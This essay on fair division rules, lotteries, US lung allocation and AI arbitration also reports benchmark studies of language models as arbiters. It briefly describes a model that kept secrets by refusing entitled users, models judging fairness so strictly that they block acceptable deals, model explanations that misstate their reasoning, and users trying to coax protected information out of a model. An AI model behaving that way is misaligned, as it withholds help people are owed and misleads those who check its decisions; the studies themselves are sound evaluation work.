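Constrained equal awards does best here. If Ben could sell water he didn't need, he would have a reason to claim an equal share of 50 units, but no reason to claim more. Under the garment rule, Ben gets half a unit more for each extra unit he claims, up to the whole supply. Claiming more than that gains him nothing, because nobody can dispute more water than there is. Proportional division has no such limit unless the steward adds one. If both neighbours claim all 100 units, every rule gives them 50 each.

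Proportional division is better at resisting invented claimants. Suppose Ana registers half of her claim in a cousin's name, so the claims are 50, 50 and 40. Constrained equal awards gives each claimant a third of the water, so Ana's family gets about 66.7 units instead of 60. The extended garment rule gives the family about 73.3 instead of 80, so in that case people gain by combining their claims. Proportional division gives the family 71.4 whether or not Ana splits her claim. A steward that can check the size of claims but not who is behind them therefore has a reason to prefer proportional division.

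Checking the claims can also make the choice of rule much less important. Suppose an inspection finds that 30 of Ana's 100 units leak from her pipes, and the steward reduces her claim to 70. Constrained equal awards still gives Ana 60 and Ben 40. Proportional division now gives about 63.6 and 36.4. Under the garment rule, Ben concedes 60 and Ana concedes 30, and they split the last 10, which gives 65 and 35. Ben's share now varies by only 5 units across the three rules, from 35 to 40, whereas before the inspection it varied from 20 to 40.

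## Allocating what cannot be divided

Ivo and Jun each claim the whole accessible flat, so all three rules for claims give them half each. But the flat can't be divided, so one of them has to get all of it, and the usual procedures for choosing between them give different results.

| Procedure | Who gets the flat | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest need | Ivo | He has fewer other homes to go to |
| Longest wait | Jun | Jun applied first |
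| Highest reported value | Jun | 90 is more than 70 |
| Highest bid | Depends on their wealth | Whoever can and will pay more wins |
| Equal lottery | Either | Each has an even chance |
| Weighted lottery | Either | The stronger claim gets better odds |
| Turns or compensation | Depends on the deal | The loser gets a later turn, or something else |

### Need, queue and price

Like the power measure, need favours Ivo because he has less to fall back on. It is the natural criterion for a flat without stairs. But someone has to assess need, and it can depend on earlier choices. If Ivo turned down an accessible home last year, Jun could fairly ask why that refusal should now give Ivo priority.

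A queue takes much less judgement. The housing office records the date of each application, and nobody can exaggerate it later. The date is a poor guide to need, though. If Ivo lost the use of his legs last month, he starts at the back. Queues also favour people who knew how to apply early and were able to wait.

Reported value favours Jun, but applicants can exaggerate without penalty. An auction discourages this by making the winner pay. Suppose the 70 and the 90 are thousands of pounds, each applicant makes a sealed bid, and the higher bidder pays the lower bid. Each person then does best by bidding honestly, so Jun wins and pays £70,000. But if Jun can raise only £50,000, Ivo wins at that price, even though Jun values the flat more. In *The Equality of Lotteries*, Saunders argues that when people have equal claims, a lottery is better than an auction because it excludes unjust influences,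 and wealth is an obvious one.

Money could also compensate the loser. On average, a coin toss would be worth 35 to Ivo and 45 to Jun. If Jun took the flat and paid Ivo £40,000, Ivo would have 40 and Jun 50, so both would do better than with the toss. But a public housing office might well refuse to let applicants sell their places. If accessible flats come up often, it could promise the loser the next one instead. If Ivo and Jun took turns in this flat, they would have to move every few months.

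### Why a lottery might respect both people

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) imagines having a drug that can save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. He would toss a coin, because giving all six an even chance seems to "best express my equal concern and respect for each person". He argues that nobody suffers the five deaths combined, and that the one person would lose as much as any of the five. He would still toss the coin if there were fifty people instead of five.

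A housing office faces a milder version of the rescue case if its budget will pay for either one specially adapted house or five stairlifts. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, agrees with Taurek that a coin toss is the only fair procedure in the rescue case, but concludes that we should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. That seems right, and it means that a steward can't settle every allocation by fairness alone. This disagreement doesn't arise with Ivo and Jun because the numbers are equal.

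The economist Peter Diamond used a similar intuition in 1967 against Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate it with two patients who have equal claims to one kidney. For the flat, the steward could toss a coin or simply choose Ivo:

| | If the coin lands heads | If it lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss for the flat | Ivo gets it | Jun gets it |
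| Choose Ivo | Ivo gets it | Ivo gets it |

If it is equally good for either of them to get the flat, the two policies have equally good results however the coin lands. State Dominance, a principle that Harsanyi's argument depends on, therefore implies that the policies are equally good. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Jun a "fair shake".

John Broome's theory of fairness explains why a steward might use a lottery. As Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* sets out the theory, a person has a claim to a good when the reason to give it to them is a duty owed to them. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If Ivo and Jun have equal claims, the only perfectly fair result is for neither to get the flat. Children sometimes reason like this when they would rather have no outing than let a sibling choose it. But leaving a home empty wastes it, so the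 steward has a strong reason to accept some unfairness. A lottery limits the unfairness by giving both applicants an equal chance, even though only one gets the flat.

Some defenders of lotteries go further and say that a lottery divides the good itself by giving each person an equal share of the probability. Piller objects that this isn't really a division, since one person still ends up with the whole flat. Broome's account is more convincing here because it doesn't require Jun to regard losing a coin toss as receiving half a home.

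### When one claim is stronger

Suppose Ivo's claim to the flat is twice as strong as Jun's. Broome suggests a weighted lottery, which would give Ivo a two-in-three chance of getting it. In 300 such disputes, the person with the weaker claim would win about 100 times.

The philosopher Brad Hooker finds this implausible. If one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger, Hooker sees nothing fair in giving the second person even one chance in a thousand. Piller replies that Broome's theory doesn't require a lottery in such a case. If the second person won, the result would be so unfair that it is fairer to give the medicine directly to the person who is dying. But when the claims are nearly equal, it seems harsh to give the slightly weaker one no chance at all.

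Taurek's view is more extreme. He thinks that if someone may keep their own arm instead of saving a stranger's life, a third party may also save that person's arm and let the stranger die. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, asks whether any difference between the third party and the arm's owner could mean that only the third party ought to save the life. One obvious difference is that the owner would lose an arm by saving the stranger, and the third party would not. A steward loses nothing whichever applicant it chooses, so it doesn't have the owner's excuse for ignoring the larger loss. Taurek also makes an exception for special obligations, and a housing office has obligations to everyone on its list.

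Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, defends weighted lotteries against their critics. Such lotteries are still hard to run, because the steward must know how much stronger one claim is than another. Knowing that Ivo has the greater need is enough to rank the applicants, but not to decide whether his chance should be 60 or 90 per cent.

### The case against the coin toss

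Nash's bargaining rule recommends an equal lottery for the flat. If Ivo's chance is p, the product of their expected gains is 70p × 90(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half, whatever the two values are. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, argues that this makes Nash's rule irrational. The argument has three main premises:

1. An arbitrator who decides for a group should be as rational about risk as an individual, which means ranking options by expected utility.
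2. Only final outcomes matter, so a lottery is worth the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
3. Fairness means giving everyone's interests equal consideration, which doesn't require giving everyone equal prospects.

If the steward values giving the flat to Ivo at 10 and giving it to Jun at 8, a coin toss is worth 9, so the steward should choose Ivo. If it values both at 10, the toss is also worth 10. A toss is never better than the best direct award, so a rational arbitrator randomises only when indifferent. Under Nash's rule, however, the toss is strictly better than either award.

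Peitler turns this into two conditions. An option that is best when lotteries are impossible must still be among the best when they are allowed, and any lottery between two equally good options must be as good as they are. Only relative utilitarianism, which adds up people's utilities after counting each person's best outcome as 1, satisfies both of these and some standard conditions, including Pareto optimality and scale invariance. The total for the flat is 1 whoever gets it, so the rule ranks the possible recipients equally, and Peitler would allow a coin toss to break the tie.

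The two rules give different results once the options are no longer tied. Suppose that if Ivo moves into the flat, his present home passes to Jun, who values it a tenth as much as the flat. The total value is now 1.1 if Ivo gets the flat and 1 if Jun does, so Peitler's rule gives it to Ivo outright. Under Nash's rule they still draw lots, with a 56 per cent chance for Ivo. Under Peitler's rule, Jun would do better to hide this mild liking for Ivo's present home, because admitting it removes any chance of getting the flat.

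A defender of lotteries would mainly dispute the second premise. Losing a fair draw may be better for Jun than losing because the steward simply picked Ivo. Broome replied to Diamond's example by including this difference in the description of the outcomes, so that a rational arbitrator can prefer the toss. Bradley and Stefánsson warn that it isn't clear how to do this without contradiction, and they favour a theory on which chances can matter in themselves. If an even chance of the flat is worth 0.6 of a flat to each applicant, tossing for it is worth 1.2 in total, compared with 1 for a direct award.

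Peitler concedes that people may care how an arbitrator decides, and that a public toss can then be better than a direct award, but sets this aside by asking readers to imagine a secret toss. Peitler also accepts that a toss can prevent a biased arbitrator from favouring someone, but assumes that the arbitrator is unbiased. A steward's designer can't rely on either assumption, since Ivo and Jun will want to know how the steward decided and have no guarantee that it is impartial. So the argument does little to rule out a public draw between equal claims. It is more useful as a warning against tossing a coin to avoid a judgement the steward could have made.

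### How the United States allocates lungs

Transplant systems make such judgements every day. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) ranks patients for each donated lung. Until 2023 it sorted them into ordered groups, such as patients with the donor's blood type within 250 nautical miles, and then ranked the patients within each group by a medical score. A single points total has replaced the groups, according to the *Guide to calculating lung composite allocation score* from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN. The weights below come from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025).

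| Factor | Points from March 2023 | Points from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency: expected survival over one year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Benefit: expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type, immune sensitivity and height, which can make a match hard to find | 15 | 14.17 |
| Being under 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Having been a living organ donor | 5 | 4.72 |
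| Short distance from the donor | 10 | 15 |

The score combines need with expected benefit but gives no points for time waited. That makes sense for lungs, because a patient who can wait three years may need a transplant less urgently than one who joined the list yesterday.

Valapour and colleagues report that OPTN ran several rounds of surveys to set the original weights, inferring people's priorities from their choices. Its lung committee then asked for more analysis of how different weights for urgency, survival and distance would affect patients. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the early evidence, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

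The weights are the most visible value judgements, but the formulas contain others. Under the current rules, the points for urgency are

23.61 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1)/24

where d is the number of days the patient can expect to live over the next year without a transplant. Someone who can expect half the year gets only about 4 points, because the formula saves most of the points for people close to death. Benefit rises in a straight line instead, so someone who can expect half of the five years after a transplant gets half the points. It also stops at five years, so a patient likely to live another thirty gets no extra credit. Doctors and statisticians can estimate how long people will live, but their estimates can't settle how steep the curve should be or whether former donors deserve a reward.

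In November 2025, OPTN's Board voted to give more weight to distance. Organs were increasingly going to patients out of the official order, and the Board hoped that shorter journeys would simplify the work and improve compliance. The other weights shrank in proportion. The effect looks small, but it can change who gets the lungs. Take two invented adult patients, Lena and Paul, who are alike in every other respect:

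| | Lena | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 73 days | 183 days |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 913 days | 1,400 days |
| Distance from the donor | 400 nautical miles | 50 nautical miles |
| Points for these factors under the old formulas | 33.6 | 33.1 |
| Points for these factors under the new formulas | 36.5 | 36.7 |

Lena would have received the lungs in April 2026, and Paul would receive them in June, though nothing about either patient has changed.

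The Board used an emergency procedure, so the public could comment only after the vote. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, says the experts on the lung committee unanimously opposed the change. In comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, one patient wrote that early modelling had suggested more deaths among high-risk people on the waiting list. A transplant doctor commented that OPTN should have enforced the existing order instead. These are opponents' accounts, and the effect on deaths isn't yet known. OPTN says the change won't completely stop organs from going to patients out of order. The new weights expire after twelve months unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces them.

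### What a steward could copy

The lung system's most useful feature is that an identifiable body publishes the weights before anyone knows which patients will compete for a particular organ. A steward allocating housing could likewise publish the weights for need and waiting time in advance. Suppose that, on scales from 0 to 100, Ivo scores 100 for need and 30 for waiting, while Jun scores 40 and 90. Ivo wins if need has more than half the weight, and Jun wins if it has less, so anyone who sets the weights after reading the two files is choosing the winner.

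An elected council or a tenants' assembly would be suitable for setting the weights, because applicants could question its members and vote them out. The steward should apply the weights without adjusting them. If it thinks they give a bad result, it can report the case and propose a change for future flats. The dispute over lungs is a reason to require consultation before a change takes effect, except in a real emergency. It is also a reason to give emergency changes an expiry date, as OPTN did. The council should also publish how often flats go to someone other than the top-ranked applicant. OPTN (2026) reported in June that it was still developing such figures for each organ.

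Published weights also allow for a lottery. Paul's lead over Lena is about a fifth of a point, which is probably smaller than the error in predicting how long either will live. A housing council could decide in advance that the steward will treat a gap of less than, say, two points as a tie and settle it by a draw. The applicants should be able to check the draw, because they can't otherwise tell whether a computer's pick was random. For example, the steward could announce beforehand that Ivo gets the flat if the first number in Saturday's national lottery is odd, and Jun gets it if it's even.

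## Checking a ruling and the model that made it

Ivo and Jun can check a public draw against Saturday's lottery result, but most rulings are harder to check. If a steward gives Ana 60 units of water and Ben 40, both can see the numbers but not whether it would have ruled differently if Ben had asked first or claimed more. The designer can find out by changing one detail of the case and comparing the new ruling with the first.

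### Seven tests for a ruling

| Test | Property | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the parties' names | Equal treatment | The steward favours a person, or a kind of name |
| Change the order of the requests | Order doesn't matter | Speaking first or last pays |
| Multiply one person's reported utilities by ten | Scale invariance | Bigger numbers win |
| Remove an option that nobody got | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The ruling depends on what people might have had |
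| Exaggerate one person's claim | Resistance to misreporting | Honest people lose |
| Search for a change that both would accept | Pareto optimality | The ruling wastes something |
| Measure what bystanders lose | Protection of third parties | The parties settled at someone else's expense |

The water dispute shows how the name test works. In the original case, Ana can use 100 units and Ben 40. In the swapped case, Ben can use 100 and Ana 40, and nothing else changes. Suppose the steward gives the person with the larger need 60 units when that person is named Ana and 70 when the name is Ben. The name Ben then seems to add 10 units. But a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so the designer should run each version perhaps fifty times and compare the averages before concluding that the model is biased.

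For the removal test, suppose Ana's pipe turns out to carry at most 80 units. She gets no more than that under any of the rules below, so the limit removes only options that resulted from none of them.

| Rule | Ana and Ben before | Ana and Ben after |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |
| Constrained equal awards | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 71.4 and 28.6 | 66.7 and 33.3 |
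| Contested garment | 80 and 20 | 70 and 30 |

Whether a change here is a fault depends on the rule the designer chose. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, Ben's share should rise, because the most that Ana could have had affects what she gets. But if the designer told the steward to use Nash's rule and Ben's share still moves, the steward isn't following that rule. The test therefore helps find out which rule a language model is actually applying, especially when several rules give the same first answer.

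No single test is enough. A steward that always poured the water away would treat both names alike, ignore the order of requests and give nobody a reason to exaggerate. It would pass the first five tests in the table and fail only when somebody looked for a Pareto improvement. The tests also cover only how the steward gets from the facts to a ruling, so someone still has to check the facts themselves, such as whether Ana's pipes leak.

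### Can models follow a ranking of users?

The easiest task for a steward is to apply a ranking that somebody else has chosen. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 language models on this and related tasks with a benchmark called Muses-Bench. Each simulated user had a job and an authority level from 1 (an intern) to 10 (a top executive). For example, a chief executive might order a project stopped while an engineer asked to continue it.

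The model saw all the requests at once and had to list which ones it would follow. Its selection score fell if it wrongly accepted or refused a request. It then had to carry out the accepted requests, which included conditions that a program could check, such as a limit of 100 words.

The best models scored well for selection, with Gemini 3 Pro at 97.3 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both at 96.9. Carrying out the requests was harder when users disagreed.

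| Model | Accuracy when requests agreed | Accuracy when requests conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4% | 82.0% |

In a follow-up much like the name test, Yang, Zhu and colleagues gave the highest authority to whoever had the most junior job title, and told the model that authority came from owning the task. Three of the four models did about as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 70.3 to 63.6 per cent, which suggests that it was partly deferring to impressive titles. A steward with the same habit might favour a tenant who signs as "Professor".

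Scheduling a meeting was the hardest task. The model had to ask several people when they were free and find a time that suited everyone who had to attend. GLM-5.3 did best, with 80.1 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 69.4 per cent. A model failed if it never settled on a time, chose one that somebody had ruled out, or assumed without evidence that a person was free.

Most of the difficulty seems to come less from the arithmetic than from keeping track of several people who each speak for themselves, which a household steward does all day. In another experiment, a single organiser spoke for the group and answered from the participants' calendars. Under the same constraints, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points across four older models. The scores also depend on the model simulating the participants. Success fell by 3 to 28 points when Yang, Zhu and colleagues used a weaker one, so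 the 80 per cent score isn't a forecast for a real office.

A steward also has to keep secrets. Noor might tell it about a medical condition she wants kept from Mia. In the benchmark's privacy test, where some users tried to talk the model into revealing protected information, Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy, but it did so partly by refusing people who were entitled to the information, and it scored only 60.4 for helping them.

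Writing the ranking more clearly into the instructions didn't reliably help. When Yang, Zhu and colleagues added a verified list of users and an explicit procedure for conflicts, accuracy rose by 7.3 points for one of four models and fell by 5.8 for another, with no clear change in the other two. *Harness-MU* uses ordinary software instead of the model to decide who may see what and whose instructions come first. A separate model call then writes each person's reply, and a final check blocks any reply containing restricted information. This raised instruction-following accuracy on the same benchmark by up to 48.9 points. A designer with a definite ranking should probably enforce it in code.

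All of this measures how well a model obeys a given rule, so a model could score 100 and still be unable to decide how to divide water between two people of equal rank. Yang, Zhu and colleagues leave the general problem of combining people's preferences to future work, and describe their fixed hierarchy as a setting of the benchmark, not a recommendation.

### Can models find a fair division?

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models of the GPT-4o generation to divide things among other people, as a steward would. They took their problems from an earlier study of human choices. In one problem, three people share three items and 5 units of money.

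| | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person's values | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second person's values | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third person's values | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If the first person gets the first item, the second person the second and the third person the third, they have 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to the second person brings everyone to 45. In the human study, 55.1 per cent of answers gave this division. GPT-4o gave it in 8 per cent of its answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 in none. The models' explanations suggested that they handed out items one at a time to whoever valued them highly, a method that can easily miss a division that looks good only when all the items are considered together.

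Two of the models did much better when they chose from a short menu of possible divisions. GPT-4o picked the equal division in more than 60 per cent of its answers to each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it in more than 70 per cent of its answers to four of them. Gemini and Llama almost never picked it, and Gemini usually picked the division with the largest total. So the menu helped models find an equal division only if they already leaned toward equality.

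The answers also changed with the order in which Hosseini and Khanna listed the items or the people, so these models would fail the order test. Current models are far better at arithmetic and would probably find the division that gives everyone 45. But that wouldn't show which division they would choose when nobody has named a rule.

A more recent study, *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), suggests that models and people still judge fairness differently. It compared models with 150 people who each answered ten questions about dividing pirate treasure. In each question, four pirates share ten items. The person or model plays one pirate, learns what the items are worth to that pirate, and says whether the pirate's share is acceptable or should be swapped for another's. Each model answered the same 1,500 questions under the same conditions.

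The models gave the same answer as the matched person between 55 and 67 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest of the main models, did so about 61 per cent of the time, less often than the much smaller Phi-4. These figures look worse than they are because people also disagreed with one another. If three people out of four accept a share, no single answer can match more than 75 per cent of them. But agreement was highest when a share was obviously too small or very large, when a steward isn't much needed.

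The models were also stricter. One standard, proportionality, requires each of the four pirates to get at least a quarter of the treasure's value by their own reckoning. Looser standards allow a little less, because items like a diamond can't be split. When people saw only their own share, and it met proportionality or one of two looser standards, they accepted it 80 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

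Han and colleagues point out that a system that judges fairness too strictly can block agreements that people would have been happy with. If Rosa's AI negotiated for her over the estate, it might turn down a division that she would have accepted.

The wording of the question also mattered. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models. When the models saw only their own share and had to judge whether it was acceptable, their reasoning mostly compared it with a quarter of the total. When they saw everyone's share and could swap, their reasoning mostly focused on their own gain, except where nobody had a reason to envy anyone.

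The same thing could happen with the water. Suppose Ana gets 71.4 units and Ben 28.6. If the designer asks whether Ben's share is acceptable, a model may approve it because he has more than half of the 40 units he could use. But if the designer asks whether Ben would rather have Ana's share, the answer is plainly yes. The designer might choose one standard of fairness over another without realising it, by how they phrase the question. Han and colleagues sensibly recommend asking the model to report which criterion it used.

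When a swap would have left both pirates at least as well off, every model took it in more than 80 per cent of cases, while people took it in fewer than half. That is encouraging for a steward looking for Pareto improvements. But a substantial share of the people gave up something to help another pirate, and most of the models never did. An AI bargaining for Jun might not offer to step aside for Ivo, even if Jun would do so out of kindness.

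Han and colleagues fine-tuned two of the smaller models on the human answers, which helped very little. One model improved on some questions by copying the most common answer, and the other's accuracy on the swap questions fell by more than 40 per cent. They suspect the available data are too scarce, so a larger set might work better. But more data from the same kind of question wouldn't teach a model about Ivo's stairs, because the study left out need and merit.

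### Consent to the procedure

A steward could pass every test and still have no right to rule. If a stranger walked into the building and announced a perfectly fair schedule for Mia's practice, she could ignore it. An arbitrator gets the right to rule from consent. The parties to a dispute agree to let a neutral outsider decide it and to accept the decision even if they lose.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit body that runs such cases, has offered an "AI Arbitrator" since November 2025. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it handles two-party construction disputes that need only documents and no live witnesses. The association trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards. Both parties have to opt in, and a speaker from the association also said in a webinar described by Mayer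 Brown (2025) that no one can be forced to use it.

A case goes through these stages:

1. The parties file their claims and documents.
2. The AI summarises each side's case, and the parties correct the summaries.
3. The AI analyses the evidence and drafts an award.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary, signs it and issues it.

Letting the parties correct the summaries is a good idea, and a steward could easily do the same. Before ruling on the flat, it could show Ivo and Jun what it believes about each of them. Ivo might then point out that the "other home" in his file is up four flights of stairs.

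There is little evidence yet of how well the system works. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that it had not issued its first award as of March 2026. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page advertises savings of 35 to 45 per cent in cost and 20 to 25 per cent in time. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) cites a larger time saving from the association, from 60–75 days to 30–45, or 40 to 50 per cent. These figures were projections, since there were not yet any awards to measure. The association planned to extend the system to other kinds of dispute later in 2026.

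As with housing standards, it is best to get consent before a dispute begins. The association also offers a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding prediction of how a case might go, to help them decide whether to settle. But if Noor and Mia could each see a simulated ruling before agreeing to let the steward decide, each would agree only when she was going to win.

A building could instead ask tenants for consent when they move in, but that consent carries less weight if the alternative is having nowhere to live. Bloomberg Government reports that lawyers for workers already see arbitration clauses in employment as favoring employers, and that AI adds to their concern about bias. A tenant should therefore be able to choose a human panel without losing the flat. No one can consent for a bystander, so if the steward works only for Mia, her contract with its maker gives it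 no authority over Noor.

Lawyers disagree about whether the parties' consent makes an award enforceable when no human signs it. American law requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, so two companies that agreed to an AI arbitrator could argue that courts should honor that choice. Amy Schmitz, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, thinks a court might well not enforce an award made entirely by AI.

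California has a stricter law, SB 574, which became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) reports that the bill, as it neared enactment, still barred arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI. The AAA opposed the bill. The Daily Journal argued that an earlier wording, which covered "any part" of the decision-making process, would make the AI Arbitrator virtually unusable in the state. The law's effect depends largely on whether drafting an award counts as part of deciding it, which it probably does if the human rarely changes the draft.

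### Reasons that the loser can check

In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award in a healthcare dispute because an AI tool had invented the legal authorities in it. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported case of its kind and reads it as a ruling against letting AI drive the decision. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* puts more weight on the invented sources and says the use of AI wasn't itself the issue. Both readings fit Taylor Wessing's (2026) account, in which the court said that an award might survive minor use of AI and that written reasons help people trust the process.

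Written reasons help only if they are true and the person who lost can check them. Ben can check by hand that 60 × 40 is the largest product available. Jun can check that the housing office published its weights in March and that Ivo scored 100 for need. Neither could check much in a paragraph about balancing all relevant considerations.

A language model's explanation may also misdescribe what the model did. Hosseini and Khanna found explanations that contained wrong comparisons of values, or that named one goal while the answer served another. So where a steward applies a formula, the reasons should come from the calculation, and the model should only put them into plain words. Where the steward uses judgement, the designer can test the reason it gives. If it says it ruled for Noor because she works nights, it should be less inclined to rule for her when the designer changes the case so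 that she works days.

### Reversible decisions first

A steward will make mistakes, so it should start with rulings it can undo. For the noise dispute, it could order alternate evenings for a month and then ask both women how it went. If the schedule is wrong, Mia has lost about fifteen evenings of practice. If the steward instead ordered the piano sold, Rosa might never get it back.

The steward can make a partial ruling on the water. Constrained equal awards, proportional division and the contested garment rule all give Ana at least 60 units and Ben at least 20, so the steward can release those amounts at once and hold back only the other 20 while the neighbours argue about which rule is right. Neither of them can then stall until the other gives in for lack of water, and the steward never has to ask for water back.

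A temporary ruling needs an end date, so that whoever benefits from it can't prolong it by stalling. A temporary ruling wouldn't work well for the flat, because moving Ivo out after six months would be cruel. The steward should therefore hear any appeal before it hands over the keys.

### Appeal to a human

Human review is useful only if the reviewer sometimes disagrees. In *AI Arbitration*, Gorer (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. An arbitrator who reads a polished draft first may look for reasons to sign it. If a reviewer upholds all 200 of a steward's rulings, it could be because the rulings are excellent or because the reviewer isn't reading them.

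A housing council could find out by giving reviewers ten files in which somebody had switched the two applicants' scores, and counting how many they caught. It could also have reviewers decide some cases from the documents alone, before they see the steward's ruling. This takes time, so for small disputes it makes sense to review only a sample of rulings and any that the loser appeals. The first appeal should be free, because Noor has only 20 a week to spend.

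The courts are a poor substitute for this kind of appeal. American judges can overturn an arbitrator's award only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or exceeding the arbitrator's powers. David Horton, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, doubts that one invented citation would be enough to overturn an award. In an earlier American case, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a man accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his claim. A federal court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether such use would have been improper. A steward's users should therefore have someone easier to reach than a court who can review the substance of a decision and change the result. Yang, Zhu and colleagues likewise say that users should be able to contest a shared assistant's decision.

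### When to decline to rule

The steward should pass the case to a human straight away if one of the parties never accepted its authority, or if it works for only one of them. It should also do so if the ruling depends on something it can't find out, such as whether Noor's 90 is really for sleep, and the loser couldn't recover from a mistake.

The tests can help identify such cases. Suppose the steward considers the flat twenty times, swapping the order of the two applications each time, and picks Ivo twelve times and Jun eight. Reporting only the first result would hide how uncertain the choice was. A person should decide, unless the housing office has already said that near-ties are settled by drawing lots.

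If the steward declines to rule on the noise, Mia keeps playing. So the steward should name the person who will decide, set a date for the decision, and put a temporary arrangement in place, such as alternate evenings.
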